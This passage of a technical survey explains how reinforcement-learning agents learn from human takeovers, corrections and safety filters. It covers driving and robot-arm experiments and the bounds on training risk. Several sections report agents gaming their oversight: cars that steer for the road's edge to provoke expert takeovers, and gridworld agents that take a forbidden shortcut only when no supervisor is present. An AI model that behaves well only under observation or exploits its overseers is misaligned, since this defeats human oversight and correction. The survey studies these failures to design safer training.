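Kelly and colleagues tested this with a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. All the policies started with 10,000 steps of ordinary demonstration, then received up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In the test drives, the policy trained by behavioural cloning left the road six times and hit one obstacle. DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's stayed on the road and hit nothing. These counts are too small to support firm conclusions, as they acknowledge, but HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily in simulation.

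The timing of the takeovers was also informative, but the copied actions don't include it. The learner was a group of networks, and the software measured how much their outputs differed each time the person took over. Kelly and colleagues averaged this difference over the last quarter of the takeovers and used the result as a danger threshold. In simulation, the finished policy collided about 12 times as often when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it. HG-DAgger did not use the threshold to train the policy.

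### Learning to recover without learning to avoid

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) object to that omission because an agent that trains only on recoveries may become very good at recovering and never learn to avoid trouble.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), a longer version of the same work, gives a small example. At the first junction, turning right is fine, but turning left takes the agent to a second junction that the supervisor considers bad, where the supervisor always takes over and turns left. The table shows the penalty for each of the four possible policies, with one point for each bad step and one for each correction the agent fails to copy.

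| First junction | Second junction | Penalty for bad steps | Penalty for miscopied corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

HG-DAgger uses only the last column, where the first policy looks perfect because it copies the supervisor's rescue without error. But an agent that follows this policy gets into trouble on every run.

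The original DAgger avoids this problem because its expert also labels the first junction. HG-DAgger would avoid it too if its initial demonstrations included someone turning right at that junction. The objection therefore matters most for an agent that starts with few demonstrations or meets junctions that the demonstrations never covered.

Spencer and colleagues' answer is to use the whole recording and divide it into three kinds of behaviour:

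- The supervisor let the early part of the agent's run pass, so it counts as good enough.
- The last stretch before the takeover counts as bad.
- The correction counts as something to copy.

The software learns a cost Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, and the agent picks the action with the lowest cost. Training pushes the cost of good-enough behaviour below a threshold B and the cost of bad behaviour above it. In situations where the supervisor had control, training also pushes the cost of the supervisor's action below that of every alternative. A weight λ sets how much copying the supervisor counts relative to the two threshold requirements. In the example, the left turn at the first junction now gets a high cost, whatever the agent does afterwards.

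The first two labels don't need a correction, so the method can also learn from a supervisor who only presses a stop button. It then has the same weakness as RLIF, because a lander that hovers without being stopped counts as "good enough".

Spencer and colleagues tried their method on a one-tenth-scale model car. They labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. The results were more mixed than the theory suggests. HG-DAgger learned to take a right turn without collisions after 560 steps, 223 of them under the person's control, while the new method needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them under the person's control. But the new method drove more smoothly, scoring 0.0135 for jerky steering, compared with 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the person. HG-DAgger's steering was probably jerkier because it had learned mostly from abrupt swerves away from walls.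 In simulation, where a program supervised, the new method needed the fewest steps of any method tested.

The team also varied how strict the supervisor was in the simulations. A very strict supervisor did so much of the driving that the agent rarely made instructive mistakes, while a very lax one gave it almost nothing to learn from. In a later experiment with a racing game, the supervising program judged similar-looking situations inconsistently. Both methods learned quickly at first but then stopped improving, because some bad driving was labeled "good enough" and some good driving was labeled "bad".

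### Who is to blame when the takeover comes late

Assuming a fixed stretch of 15 bad steps makes sense if the supervisor reacts promptly, but people often react late. They get distracted, they don't notice small errors until the errors add up, or they have come to trust the agent and wait to see whether it will correct itself. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path while the supervisor waits until it is about to hit a tree. The agent then learns how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the path.

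An agent that copies its supervisor learns less from late takeovers than from early ones, even with the same amount of data. Zhu and colleagues used HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid robot on three datasets of the same size, with a program as the supervisor. The robot's average reward was 4,165 with short takeover delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays.

They also make it harder to tell which action was at fault. The mistake may lie 30 steps back, among many steps of good driving. If the software labels all 30 steps as bad, it punishes the good driving, but labeling only the last five as bad may leave the mistake marked as good.

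Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), asks the supervisor for one extra piece of information, a rough grade for each takeover:

1. The agent had made a minor mistake.
2. It would have crashed within ten steps, or had slowed down badly or missed a clear opportunity.
3. It needed rescuing at once.
4. It had crashed already, or the supervisor couldn't prevent it.

The software then compares stretches of 30 steps. A stretch that ended in a takeover counts as worse than an undisturbed one, provided the takeover's grade is at least as high as the grade of error the supervisor was tolerating during the undisturbed stretch. Otherwise the comparison could be wrong, because a tolerant supervisor may allow worse driving than the driving a strict supervisor interrupts.

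From these comparisons the software learns a cost for each single action. If the costs in two stretches add up to C₁ and C₂, the model's probability that the first was worse is

e^C₁ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂)

With totals of 3 and 1, this probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the costs until the probabilities fit the comparisons. Steady driving occurs in both kinds of stretch, so raising its cost would also raise the totals of the undisturbed stretches. Drifting occurs mainly before takeovers, so training should assign most of the cost to it, without anyone having to identify the step where things went wrong.

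The comparisons alone weren't enough, so the software also adds random errors to the supervisor's actions and trains the model to give each altered action a penalty equal to the size of the error. Without this step, 99% of Zhu and colleagues' runs on a simulated highway ended in a crash or off the road. The finished agent copies the supervisor where it has recordings of them and avoids high-penalty actions everywhere.

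In the driving tests, human supervisors watched cars in three simulated traffic scenes. The table shows the share of later runs that ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Spencer and colleagues' labels | 100% | 30% | 44% |

On the highway, the LfDI car also got nearly twice as far as the HG-DAgger car. The car trained with Spencer and colleagues' labels drove fastest but failed every time, presumably because much of the driving labelled "good enough" was leading up to a takeover. At the intersection, the differences between the methods were hardly larger than the variation between measurements.

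The experiment favoured a method built for delays, because Zhu and colleagues asked the supervisors to tolerate larger errors as training went on. LfDI's highway figure also includes extra recordings made with nobody supervising, in which every crash automatically got grade 4. Without those recordings, 50% of its runs ended early, which is still much better than 85%. The grades matter too, since the share of runs that ended early rose to 58% when the software used the delay the supervisors had been asked for instead of the one they reported.

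A takeover can also come too early, and then the agent gets a long demonstration of things it can already do. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers the timing from the person's first few movements. The takeover came too late if the person begins by undoing the robot's last movement, and too early if the robot would have made the same movements as the person. In this system the robot itself asks for help, and after every takeover it adjusts how readily it asks. In most tests, this led to higher success rates than the alternatives with the same number of expert actions to learn from.

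### What people do when they supervise a robot

All these methods assume that the correction is good, or at least good enough to copy. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked this assumption in the study of eight people described earlier. The study covered three tasks and about 200,000 recorded steps, of which humans controlled about 40,000.

To judge the steps, the researchers first trained a strong policy for each task and estimated how valuable each situation and action was. By these estimates, the value of the robot's situation had levelled off or fallen over the steps before a takeover. From this they concluded that people react to stalled progress rather than to a single bad action.

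A simple model of this predicts a takeover when the value has changed by less than some threshold over a short window. In the best-fitting version, the value had to *fall* by 0.158 over nine steps, so people seem to have reacted to losses of progress more than to pauses. On held-out recordings, the model caught 61% of the steps with a takeover, while a model that looks for a single bad action caught 45%. Only 17.5% of the first model's alarms were correct, compared with 11.4% for the second. Progress therefore explains the timing of takeovers better than single mistakes do, but it leaves most of the timing unexplained. The protocol may have contributed to the link with progress, since participants were there to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

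The researchers scored each action by dividing the number of steps to the goal after that action by the number after the best action, so a perfect action scores 1 and higher scores are worse. People's corrections averaged 3.16, while demonstrations of the same tasks averaged 1.91. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it was when the person took control.

These scores come from a learned estimate, so they are probably more reliable as a ranking than as literal counts of steps. The estimate may also undervalue any approach that the strong policy doesn't use, but this would affect demonstrations too, and corrections still scored worse. One plausible reason is that a demonstrator starts from a convenient position, whereas a supervisor who takes over has to start from whatever situation the robot has got into.

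People also often seemed to solve the task differently from the robot. In the situations where they had taken over, the policy the robot eventually learned preferred other actions, with higher estimated values, although robot and human succeeded about equally often. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that a person may, for example, grasp an object from the right while the robot is learning to grasp it from the left. The person can't see which approach the robot is learning. A robot that copies such corrections faithfully has to learn two incompatible habits, and an average of the two may miss the object.

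So the supervisor's correction is a hint about where to look for a solution, but often a poor example of one. This is a serious problem for HG-DAgger and for the part of Spencer and colleagues' method that copies the supervisor's actions.

### Rewarding the correction without rewarding the mistake

Teegavarapu and colleagues' own algorithm, Q-OIL, treats corrections as hints. The agent learns from an ordinary task reward, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and receives a small bonus for every step the human controlled. The bonus makes it try actions like the human's. If the human's actions are worse than its own, the task reward should eventually outweigh the bonus.

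A bonus on the correction also raises the value of the mistake just before it, because value estimates pass backwards to earlier steps.

A three-step example shows this. The stairwell robot swerves towards the stairs, the supervisor steers it back, and the robot's next move completes a delivery worth 1. If the robot had gone straight on, it would have delivered one step sooner. As in the simulations, the discount factor is 0.99 and the bonus is 0.025. The value of each situation is the value of the best action available in it.

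With a single estimate, working backwards:

- The delivery is worth 1.
- The correction is worth 0.025 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.015.
- The swerve is worth 0.99 × 1.015 = 1.005.
- Going straight on is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.

The robot has now learned to prefer swerving, the mistake that makes the human take over, much as one driving agent learned to seek takeovers. A longer takeover would make the problem worse, because every step of it earns the bonus.

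Q-OIL keeps two estimates. The *task* estimate ignores the bonus. The *optimistic* estimate adds the bonus to the immediate reward but takes the value of everything that follows from the task estimate:

optimistic value = task reward + bonus + discount factor × task value of what follows

The robot chooses its actions by the optimistic estimate, which still values the correction at 1.015, so at the edge of the stairs it tends to steer back. But only the task estimate, which values the correction at 0.99, is used to value earlier actions. The swerve is therefore worth 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98, slightly less than the 0.99 for going straight on. The difference is small because swerving and then correcting delays the robot by only one step. The value of 0.98 is accurate if the robot has learned to steer itself back, but otherwise it is far too high.

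The software also trains the policy to copy the corrections, with a small weight of 0.1. As the robot improves and people intervene less often, steps with a bonus make up a shrinking share of its data, so the bonus's effect fades without anyone switching it off.

The second estimate proved necessary in practice. On a grid of 20 by 20 squares, an agent with a single estimate spread the bonus over every square it had visited and got stuck, while an agent with two reached the goal. In the robot simulations, varying the bonus between 0.01 and 0.5 hardly changed the success rate with two estimates, but with a single estimate the rate fell as the bonus grew.

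When real people supervised simulated robots, Q-OIL did better than all the older methods it was compared with, including HG-DAgger. On a real arm that put a pen in a bowl, unbuttoned a shirt and inserted a peg, Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% higher than the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all of these runs.

They then used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained robot model on two tasks that need both arms. They compared it with BC+RL, which combines reinforcement learning with copying but lacks the bonus.

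| Task | Success with BC+RL | Success with Q-OIL | Human control with BC+RL | Human control with Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The pouring figures come from only ten attempts per method, so the difference there is four successes.

An agent gains more from treating corrections as hints when the corrections are worse. When Teegavarapu and colleagues simulated supervisors who never failed, HG-DAgger and similar methods could compete with Q-OIL. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest supervisors, who succeeded at the tasks only about half the time.

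### Comparing the correction with the action it replaced

A takeover also shows what the person *didn't* want, namely the action the robot was about to carry out. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store both actions and read the takeover as a preference for one over the other. The robot's value estimates learn only from the executed action, which avoids crediting a rescue to the move that made it necessary. The rejected action serves only for comparison. Training reduces

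gate × (distance from the human's action − distance from the rejected action)

so it pulls the policy towards what the person did and away from what the robot had proposed.

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly this applies in each situation. The software trains it towards

σ(value of the human's action − value of the robot's current action)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two actions are equally good, the result is 0.5, and if the human's is better by 1, it is 0.73. The comparison uses the action the robot would choose *now*, so an old correction loses influence once the robot has found something better.

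Teegavarapu and colleagues' data suggest that such a gate is badly needed. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so a rule that always favoured the human would often favour the worse action. But this gate closes only partway. On tasks where success earns 1 and everything else earns 0, values should lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the target stays above about 0.27 even when the human's action is far worse.

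Mo and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a real robot arm. They measured success rates on the finished policies, without human intervention. HIL-SERL uses corrections as extra experience for reinforcement learning, and SILRI also trains a separate policy to imitate them.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SILRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell from above | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
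| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

The preferences can't replace the task reward. On the bell task, the easiest one, success fell from 100% to 34% when the robot learned from preferences alone. Success was 76% with a gate fixed at 0.5 everywhere. The learned gate also averages about 0.5, but it did better because it varies. It is high close to the bell, where an approach from the side would tip the bell over, and lower elsewhere.

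Nobody has yet compared OHP-RL directly with Q-OIL, and their published results come from different tasks. Both use the human's correction to guide reinforcement learning. Q-OIL makes the robot more likely to choose the human's action, without discouraging the action the robot proposed. OHP-RL also discourages the proposed action, which makes sense if the person stepped in because of it. But the proposed action may have been harmless if the person stepped in only because they had lost patience after a long stall.

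In the main sandbag experiment by Mo and colleagues, the operator moved the arm to a position close to a good path for the task. In a second version, the operator only moved it out of danger. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. The safety-only takeovers kept both robots safe but taught them less, because pulling the arm away from danger doesn't show it how to move a sandbag. SILRI relied more on imitation and lost more.

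## When the agent learns to rely on being rescued

An agent can complete every supervised run and still fail alone, because the supervisor did the difficult parts. *Reliance* is this dependence of a policy on overrides. It can arise because the agent never practised the difficult parts, or because provoking a takeover earns it more reward.

Suppose a simulated car earns up to 1 point per step for progress along a road. An expert driver earns the full point. The half-trained car averages 0.6 points per step when it drives itself, and it needs the expert for 10 steps in every 100 even when it drives as well as it can. It then earns 90 × 0.6 + 10 × 1 = 64 points over 100 steps. If it steers for the edge of the road at every step, the expert has to drive the whole way, and the 100 steps earn 100 points. If the software credits all the points to the car's policy, training favours steering for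 the edge. Without the expert, the same policy leaves the road almost at once and earns about 0.

Penalizing the agent for each step under the expert's control can reverse this, if the penalty is about the right size. The table shows the points earned over 100 steps.

| Charge per expert-controlled step | Car drives as well as it can | Car provokes constant takeovers | Car stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
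| 0 | 64 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 59 | 50 | 0 |
| 7 | −6 | −600 | 0 |

Any takeover penalty above 0.4 makes driving score better than provoking takeovers. Above 6.4, even the car's best driving loses points, so the car scores higher by never setting off, provided nobody takes over while it is parked. This upper limit rises as the car improves. Once the car needs help in only 2 of every 100 steps, the penalty must exceed 30 before staying parked scores higher.

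Recording the executed action instead of the proposed one stops the software from crediting the expert's correction to the car's swerve. But the car itself carried out the earlier steps that brought it near the edge, and those steps still look valuable because good driving followed them. Q-OIL's separate value estimates limit a similar effect. Learning rules that disregard overrides should in theory avoid this problem, but the proofs don't cover a supervisor who never lets the car drive off the road.

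### A car that steered for the edge of the road

In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a car in the MetaDrive simulator under a *guardian*. The guardian combined an expert driving program, which the team had trained beforehand and which reached its destination in 86% of test runs, with a switch that checked every action the car proposed. The expert took over if its probability of choosing that action (strictly, a probability density, because steering is continuous) was below a threshold η. The guardian therefore stepped in when the car drove inefficiently as well as when it drove dangerously.

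The car earned reward for moving towards its destination, plus 20 for arriving. It trained for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, on 100 road scenes with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. After each round of training, the team tested it without the guardian on 50 other scenes.

With the guardian, the car had almost no collisions in training. When tested without the guardian, it reached its destination in 85% of runs, almost as often as the expert, and averaged 0.56 collisions per run compared with the expert's 1.26. A car that trained without a guardian, using the same basic algorithm (SAC) and a penalty for collisions, succeeded in 68% of runs and averaged 8.68 collisions per run.

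The car's success rate in training matched the expert's from the start because the expert took over whenever the car drove badly, so only the tests without the guardian could show how well the car drove on its own.

In a further experiment, Peng and colleagues removed their limit on how much the expert could drive. Takeovers became extremely frequent, and the car learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. When tested without the expert, it left the road every time and never reached its destination. The car learned with SAC, an off-policy method, so off-policy learning was not enough to keep it from relying on the expert.

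The limit works as a constraint on training. The software looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those that need the expert for no more than C steps per run, where C is 20 and a run can last 1,500 steps. It does this by putting a price λ on each expert-controlled step and maximising

total reward − λ × (expert-controlled steps − C)

with later steps discounted in both totals. This is the charge from the example above, except that nobody has to guess its size. The software raises λ while the expert is driving too much and lowers it when the car needs less help than the limit allows.

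The penalty on takeovers is usually set by adding up the excess over the limit as training proceeds. The penalty therefore peaks just as takeovers fall to the limit, and it overshoots. Peng and colleagues instead used a PID controller, a standard engineering tool that also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing.

They then removed or replaced one part of the method at a time:

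| Version of the method | Success when tested alone |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85% |
| Without the extra training step that values the expert's actions above the car's | 80% |
| Without any reward from the simulator | 79% |
| With the usual way of adjusting λ | 67% |
| With a switch that reacts only to the distance from other vehicles and the road's edge | 57% |
| Without the limit on takeovers | 0% |

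Like the lander that learned to hover, the car in the third row learned only from takeovers, yet it usually completed the route. This is probably because its guardian also took over when the car made poor progress, so the car couldn't avoid takeovers by standing still. In Pronovost and colleagues' terms, the guardian's overrides were highly informative.

The threshold η sets how much freedom the car has. At 0, the guardian never steps in. As η rose above 0.05, the car's performance fell because it could explore less. When the threshold is so high that the expert does all the driving, λ grows very large and damages training.

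The team also tried two weaker experts, earlier versions of the same program that succeeded in 60% and 30% of tests. The weaker the expert, the more collisions the car had in training and the less reward it earned in tests. Peng and colleagues suggest that a poor expert takes over erratically, which disrupts the car's exploration. RLIF did well with clumsy supervisors, but they were good at deciding when to step in. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the same program drives and sets the standard for takeovers, so a weaker expert does both worse.

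In a small trial, a person replaced the expert on a single map. After 15,000 steps, the car succeeded in 90% of tests, with about six collisions during training. A version of SAC that limits collisions but has no supervisor took 185,000 steps to reach 94%.

### Charging more for a worse mistake

A human supervisor makes it harder to decide which actions to penalize, because people often react late. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) addresses this with HACO, a method that uses no reward from the simulator. When a person takes over, the software raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the action the person rejected. It then passes these values back to earlier steps. Because the high values come from the person's corrections, the agent can learn especially high values for the steps that lead to a takeover.

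HACO therefore charges the car for takeovers, but only at the first step of each one, since that is the action the person objected to. The charge is

1 − cosine similarity of the car's action and the person's action

The cosine similarity depends on the angle between the two actions when drawn as arrows. Suppose an action is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration, and the car proposes (0.5, 0.5), which turns right while speeding up. If the person does the same, the charge is 0. If the person turns left while speeding up, (−0.5, 0.5), the arrows are at right angles and the charge is 1. If the person turns left and brakes, (−0.5, −0.5), the arrows point in opposite directions and the charge is 2.

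A person may take over late, when the car is already correcting its own mistake. The car's action then resembles the person's, so the penalty is small, whereas a fixed penalty would punish the correction. But the formula ignores the size of an action. Gentle and hard braking in a straight line point in the same direction, so a car that brakes far too gently receives no penalty.

Li and colleagues tested HACO and three variants of it on roads the car had not seen in training, with nobody supervising:

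| Version of HACO | Success when tested alone |
|---|---|
| Full method | 83% |
| Person takes over less often, but for longer | 40% |
| Flat charge of 1 for a takeover | 0% |
| No charge | 0% |

Without a penalty for takeovers, the car drove at the edge of the road. With a flat penalty, it never left its starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this to badly timed takeovers, which made it hard for the car to identify correct driving. The penalty may also have been too high relative to what the car could gain by driving, as in the last row of the first table. Some variants were trained only once, so the 40% is uncertain, but Peng and colleagues also found that a car trained without a penalty drove at the edge of the road when its supervisor was a program.

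The full method needed 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 8,316 of those steps. The car had about 30 safety violations in training. SAC with collision penalties had about 2,770, but it trained for a million steps and reached a similar success rate of 82%. The rates were 1.0 and 2.8 violations per thousand steps, so most of the reduction came from needing less training, and a smaller part from making each step safer.

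HACO's cars drove too cautiously and often gave way at junctions, because people usually slow a car down when they rescue it. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) added a second penalty that should discourage needless braking. It predicts how the vehicles behind would respond if the car held its current action for a short time, and penalises actions that would disrupt traffic.

### How loose the bounds on training risk are

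Peng and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the danger during training. They measure risk as the expected number of unsafe steps, with later steps discounted. With their discount factor γ of 0.99, a car that was unsafe at every step would have a risk of 100. Their bound is

risk ≤ ε / (1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + K × γ / (1 − γ))

Here ε is the highest probability that the expert's own action is unsafe at any step, η is the guardian's threshold, and K is the size of the range of actions the guardian accepts.

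Suppose the expert makes an unsafe move once in 1,000 steps, η is 0.05 and K is 1. The bound is then 0.1 × (1 + 20 + 99) = 12. The expert driving alone has a risk of at most 0.1, so the bound would still hold if training were 120 times as dangerous as leaving the expert in control.

Most of the 12 comes from the last term. The proof should count only how much the car's action *increases* the expert's future risk, but to keep the algebra simple, it adds all of that risk again at every step. The bound is more useful for showing which factors matter, since it falls when the expert is safer or the guardian is stricter. The tests with weaker experts fit this pattern.

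A program can check every action, but a person may fail to take over when they should. HACO's appendix adds a term κ for missed takeovers, and Huang and colleagues repeat the same bound in *HAIM-DRL*. The steps of the proof lead to

risk ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) × (ε + κ + ε × K × γ / (1 − γ))

If ε and κ are both 0.001 and K is 1, this gives 100 × (0.001 + 0.001 + 0.099) = 10.1. Both papers have ε² instead of ε in the last term, which would reduce the result to 0.21, but nothing in the proof justifies the square.

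Each percentage point of missed takeovers adds 1 to the bound, so a κ of 0.1 raises it to about 20. In the driving tests by Zhu and colleagues, supervisors sometimes failed to react in time, apart from the delays the researchers had asked for.

All three papers also rely on an assumption that training could break. In the formal proof, κ is the size of the range of unsafe actions that the person lets pass, and it doesn't measure how often the agent chooses them. If that range covers a thousandth of all steering angles and the agent steers at random, it will rarely choose one of them. But an agent that gains from those angles could learn to choose them at every step, as the Road Runner agent learned to use the gap in its Blocker. The proofs rule this out by treating the agent's probability density as if it never exceeded 1. Without that assumption, the risk could be far above the bound.

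### Keeping the same safeguard in deployment

Limiting or penalizing rescues trains the agent to manage without its supervisor. The alternative is to let the agent rely on the safeguard and never remove it. If a program always replaces a robot's swerve at the stairwell with a step straight ahead, the robot will still deliver its parcels even if it keeps trying to swerve.

A *safety filter* is a program of this kind, which checks each proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones. A perfect filter prevents every safety violation and restricts the agent no more than that requires. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that an agent that trains and operates inside a perfect filter can perform as well as the best safe policy, with no safety term in its reward.

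Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tested the idea on four-legged robots in a touchdown game. Two robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

The team first trained the filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. The filter lets an action through if it predicts the action is safe, and otherwise searches for a similar action that is. If it finds none, it hands control to a backup policy trained only to stay safe. The team then kept this filter on while training the robots to play, and also in deployment.

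These robots won 76.5% of their simulated games, and 90.0% of their games had no safety violations. For comparison, the researchers trained robots with four standard methods and no filter, then tested them with and without the same filter.

| Training method | Wins without filter | Wins with filter added | Violation-free games without filter | Violation-free games with filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
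| Ending a run at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| Adjustable price on violations | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |

Adding the filter afterwards made every group safer but hardly changed how often the robots won. These robots had not learned to play with a filter, so they kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept interrupting them. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter afterwards cut the win rate of the robots in the first row from 68.1% to 46.0% and made them no safer.

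Wu and colleagues also had a real robot play against a person, with ten trials in each role. The robot that had trained with the filter scored in seven trials as attacker and held out until time ran out in seven as defender. It violated safety in two trials as attacker and one as defender. The best of the other robots succeeded in five trials as attacker and six as defender, with violations in four and two. Ten trials per role are too few to establish the size of the difference, but the robots ranked in the same order as in the simulations.

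One simulated game in ten still included a violation, so the filter was clearly imperfect and the theorem doesn't guarantee the actual robot's safety. *FAITH* (2026), another method that trains a policy through a learned filter, has the same limitation because its filter only approximates the one in its proof. *FAITH* does guard against catastrophic forgetting in the filter by continuing to train the filter on old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe moments.

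The approach also depends on a working filter. Wu and colleagues did not test their robots without it. They observe that during training the filter braked or steadied the robot near danger, so the policy did not have to learn about danger from its own failures. Without the filter, the robot would probably fall or collide more often. The filter in turn needs reliable information, which in the trials with a person came from two base stations at the corners of the field and trackers worn by both players. If a tracker fails, the robot may lose the filter and have to rely on a policy that has never operated without it.

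Developers could also try to reduce the agent's dependence gradually. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests using a shield early in training and removing it as the agent's own policy becomes safe. The catastrophic forgetting in the Pong experiments is a reason to be cautious about removing it.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, keep the safeguard but let it do less as the agent improves. They argue that an ordinary filter makes reliance hard to unlearn. Whenever it steps in, many different proposals lead to the same executed action, so the agent learns little about which proposal would have been better. Their method, AutoSafe, blends the two actions instead:

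executed action = (1 − w) × agent's action + w × safe action

The weight w rises from 0 when the agent is well within the safe region to 1 at the region's boundary, where the safe controller takes over completely. A second quantity, which the agent learns along with its policy, sets how sharply w rises. Halfway to the boundary, w might be 0.38 with a gradual setting and 0.08 with a sharp one.

Cao and colleagues compared blending with hard switching on a cart that balances a pole. The safe controller always pulled the cart to the centre of its track, but the task was to balance the pole 10 or 20 centimetres from the centre. With hard switching, overrides became less frequent for about 20,000 steps and then levelled off, whereas with blending, the average weight on the safe controller kept falling. AutoSafe had no safety violations in any of four simulated tasks, and the weight also fell during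 training on a real cart.

A falling weight means the agent needs the safe controller less often, but it may still depend on it. When the task conflicted more with the safe controller, the agent learned a sharper setting, which gave it more control near the boundary and let it earn more reward. The hard limit at the boundary limits how much control the agent can take there.

### When nobody is watching

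An agent that can behave well alone may not do so if its training gave it a reason to behave well only under supervision. Leike and colleagues built a gridworld for this *absent-supervisor problem*. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. A shortcut crosses a tile where the agent loses 30 points if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The supervisor is present in a randomly chosen half of episodes, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there.

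The designers want the agent to take the long way every time, but both agents they tested, A2C and Rainbow, learned to take the short cut whenever the supervisor was absent. Leike and colleagues compare this with the diesel cars that changed their behaviour when they detected an emissions test.

A limit on takeovers wouldn't help, because these agents don't provoke the supervisor. One proposed remedy is an extra penalty based on how much the agent's actions reveal about whether the supervisor is present. The penalty is zero if the agent behaves identically with or without the supervisor. An agent that always takes the short cut would therefore avoid it, so the ordinary penalty for crossing the tile would still be needed to deter the short cut.

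The other proposal is random inspection, which Leike and colleagues relate to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates always feel watched. Suppose the short cut saves 4 steps and the agent can't tell whether anyone is inspecting. With inspections in half of all episodes and a 30-point penalty, an agent that takes the short cut loses 0.5 × 30 = 15 points on average and gains only 4, so it does better by always taking the long way. Inspecting slightly more than 4 in 30 episodes, or about 13%, would be enough. In general, the chance of inspection multiplied by the penalty has to exceed what the agent gains by misbehaving.

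Random inspection works only if the agent can't tell when it is being inspected, which may be hard to arrange outside a gridworld. In a car, the weight of a safety driver on the seat might be enough to tip it off. Inspection also gives an agent a reason to behave well, but not the skill. Peng and colleagues' car would have driven off the road whether or not it expected an inspection, and they could discover this safely only because they tested it alone in a simulator. When 13% of episodes are inspected, the other 87% have no safety net, so the method is better suited to mistakes that a penalty can deter than to catastrophes that must never happen.

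## Asking a mentor before acting

The supervisors in the experiments so far had to watch the agent and notice danger in time. The agent can also do this itself, by stopping to ask when it is unsure. The supervisor, now its *mentor*, then chooses the action. A delivery robot on an unfamiliar floor would wait at the stairwell until its mentor told it to go straight.

Asking a mentor first suits irreversible errors, because the agent gets advice before its first mistake and never has to try a bad action to learn that it is bad. It also demands less of the supervisor. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that a watching supervisor may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even one they would never carry out themselves. A mentor only needs to know something safe to do next, and doesn't have to watch through the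 long uneventful stretches that made blocking so labour-intensive.

Each answer from the mentor is both a safety net and a training signal, because it replaces whatever the agent might have done and shows the agent what to do in that situation. A Blocker needs examples of attempted catastrophes, which a careful agent rarely produces. An agent that asks a mentor can learn from safe actions alone, but knowing when to ask is hard.

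### How small risks add up

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this problem mathematically. At each step, their agent observes its situation and either acts or asks the mentor. Every action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through a run of T steps is therefore the product

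payoff at step 1 × payoff at step 2 × … × payoff at step T

and the agent tries to make this as large as possible.

With a payoff of 0.999 per step, the probability of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000 = 0.37. Raising that to 99% requires a payoff of about 0.99999 per step. Most research on learning from a stream of decisions only requires the *average* loss per step to shrink towards zero as runs get longer, but here the *total* extra risk has to shrink towards zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell measure this extra risk, the agent's *regret*, as the product of the mentor's payoffs minus the product of the agent's payoffs in the same situations. If the mentor would survive with probability 0.98 and the agent with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.03.

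The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. Its only information is what the mentor did when asked. To use an answer anywhere else, it has to assume that advice carries over between similar situations, which the model calls *local generalization*:

difference in payoff between the mentor's action for this situation and the mentor's action for another one ≤ L × distance between the two situations

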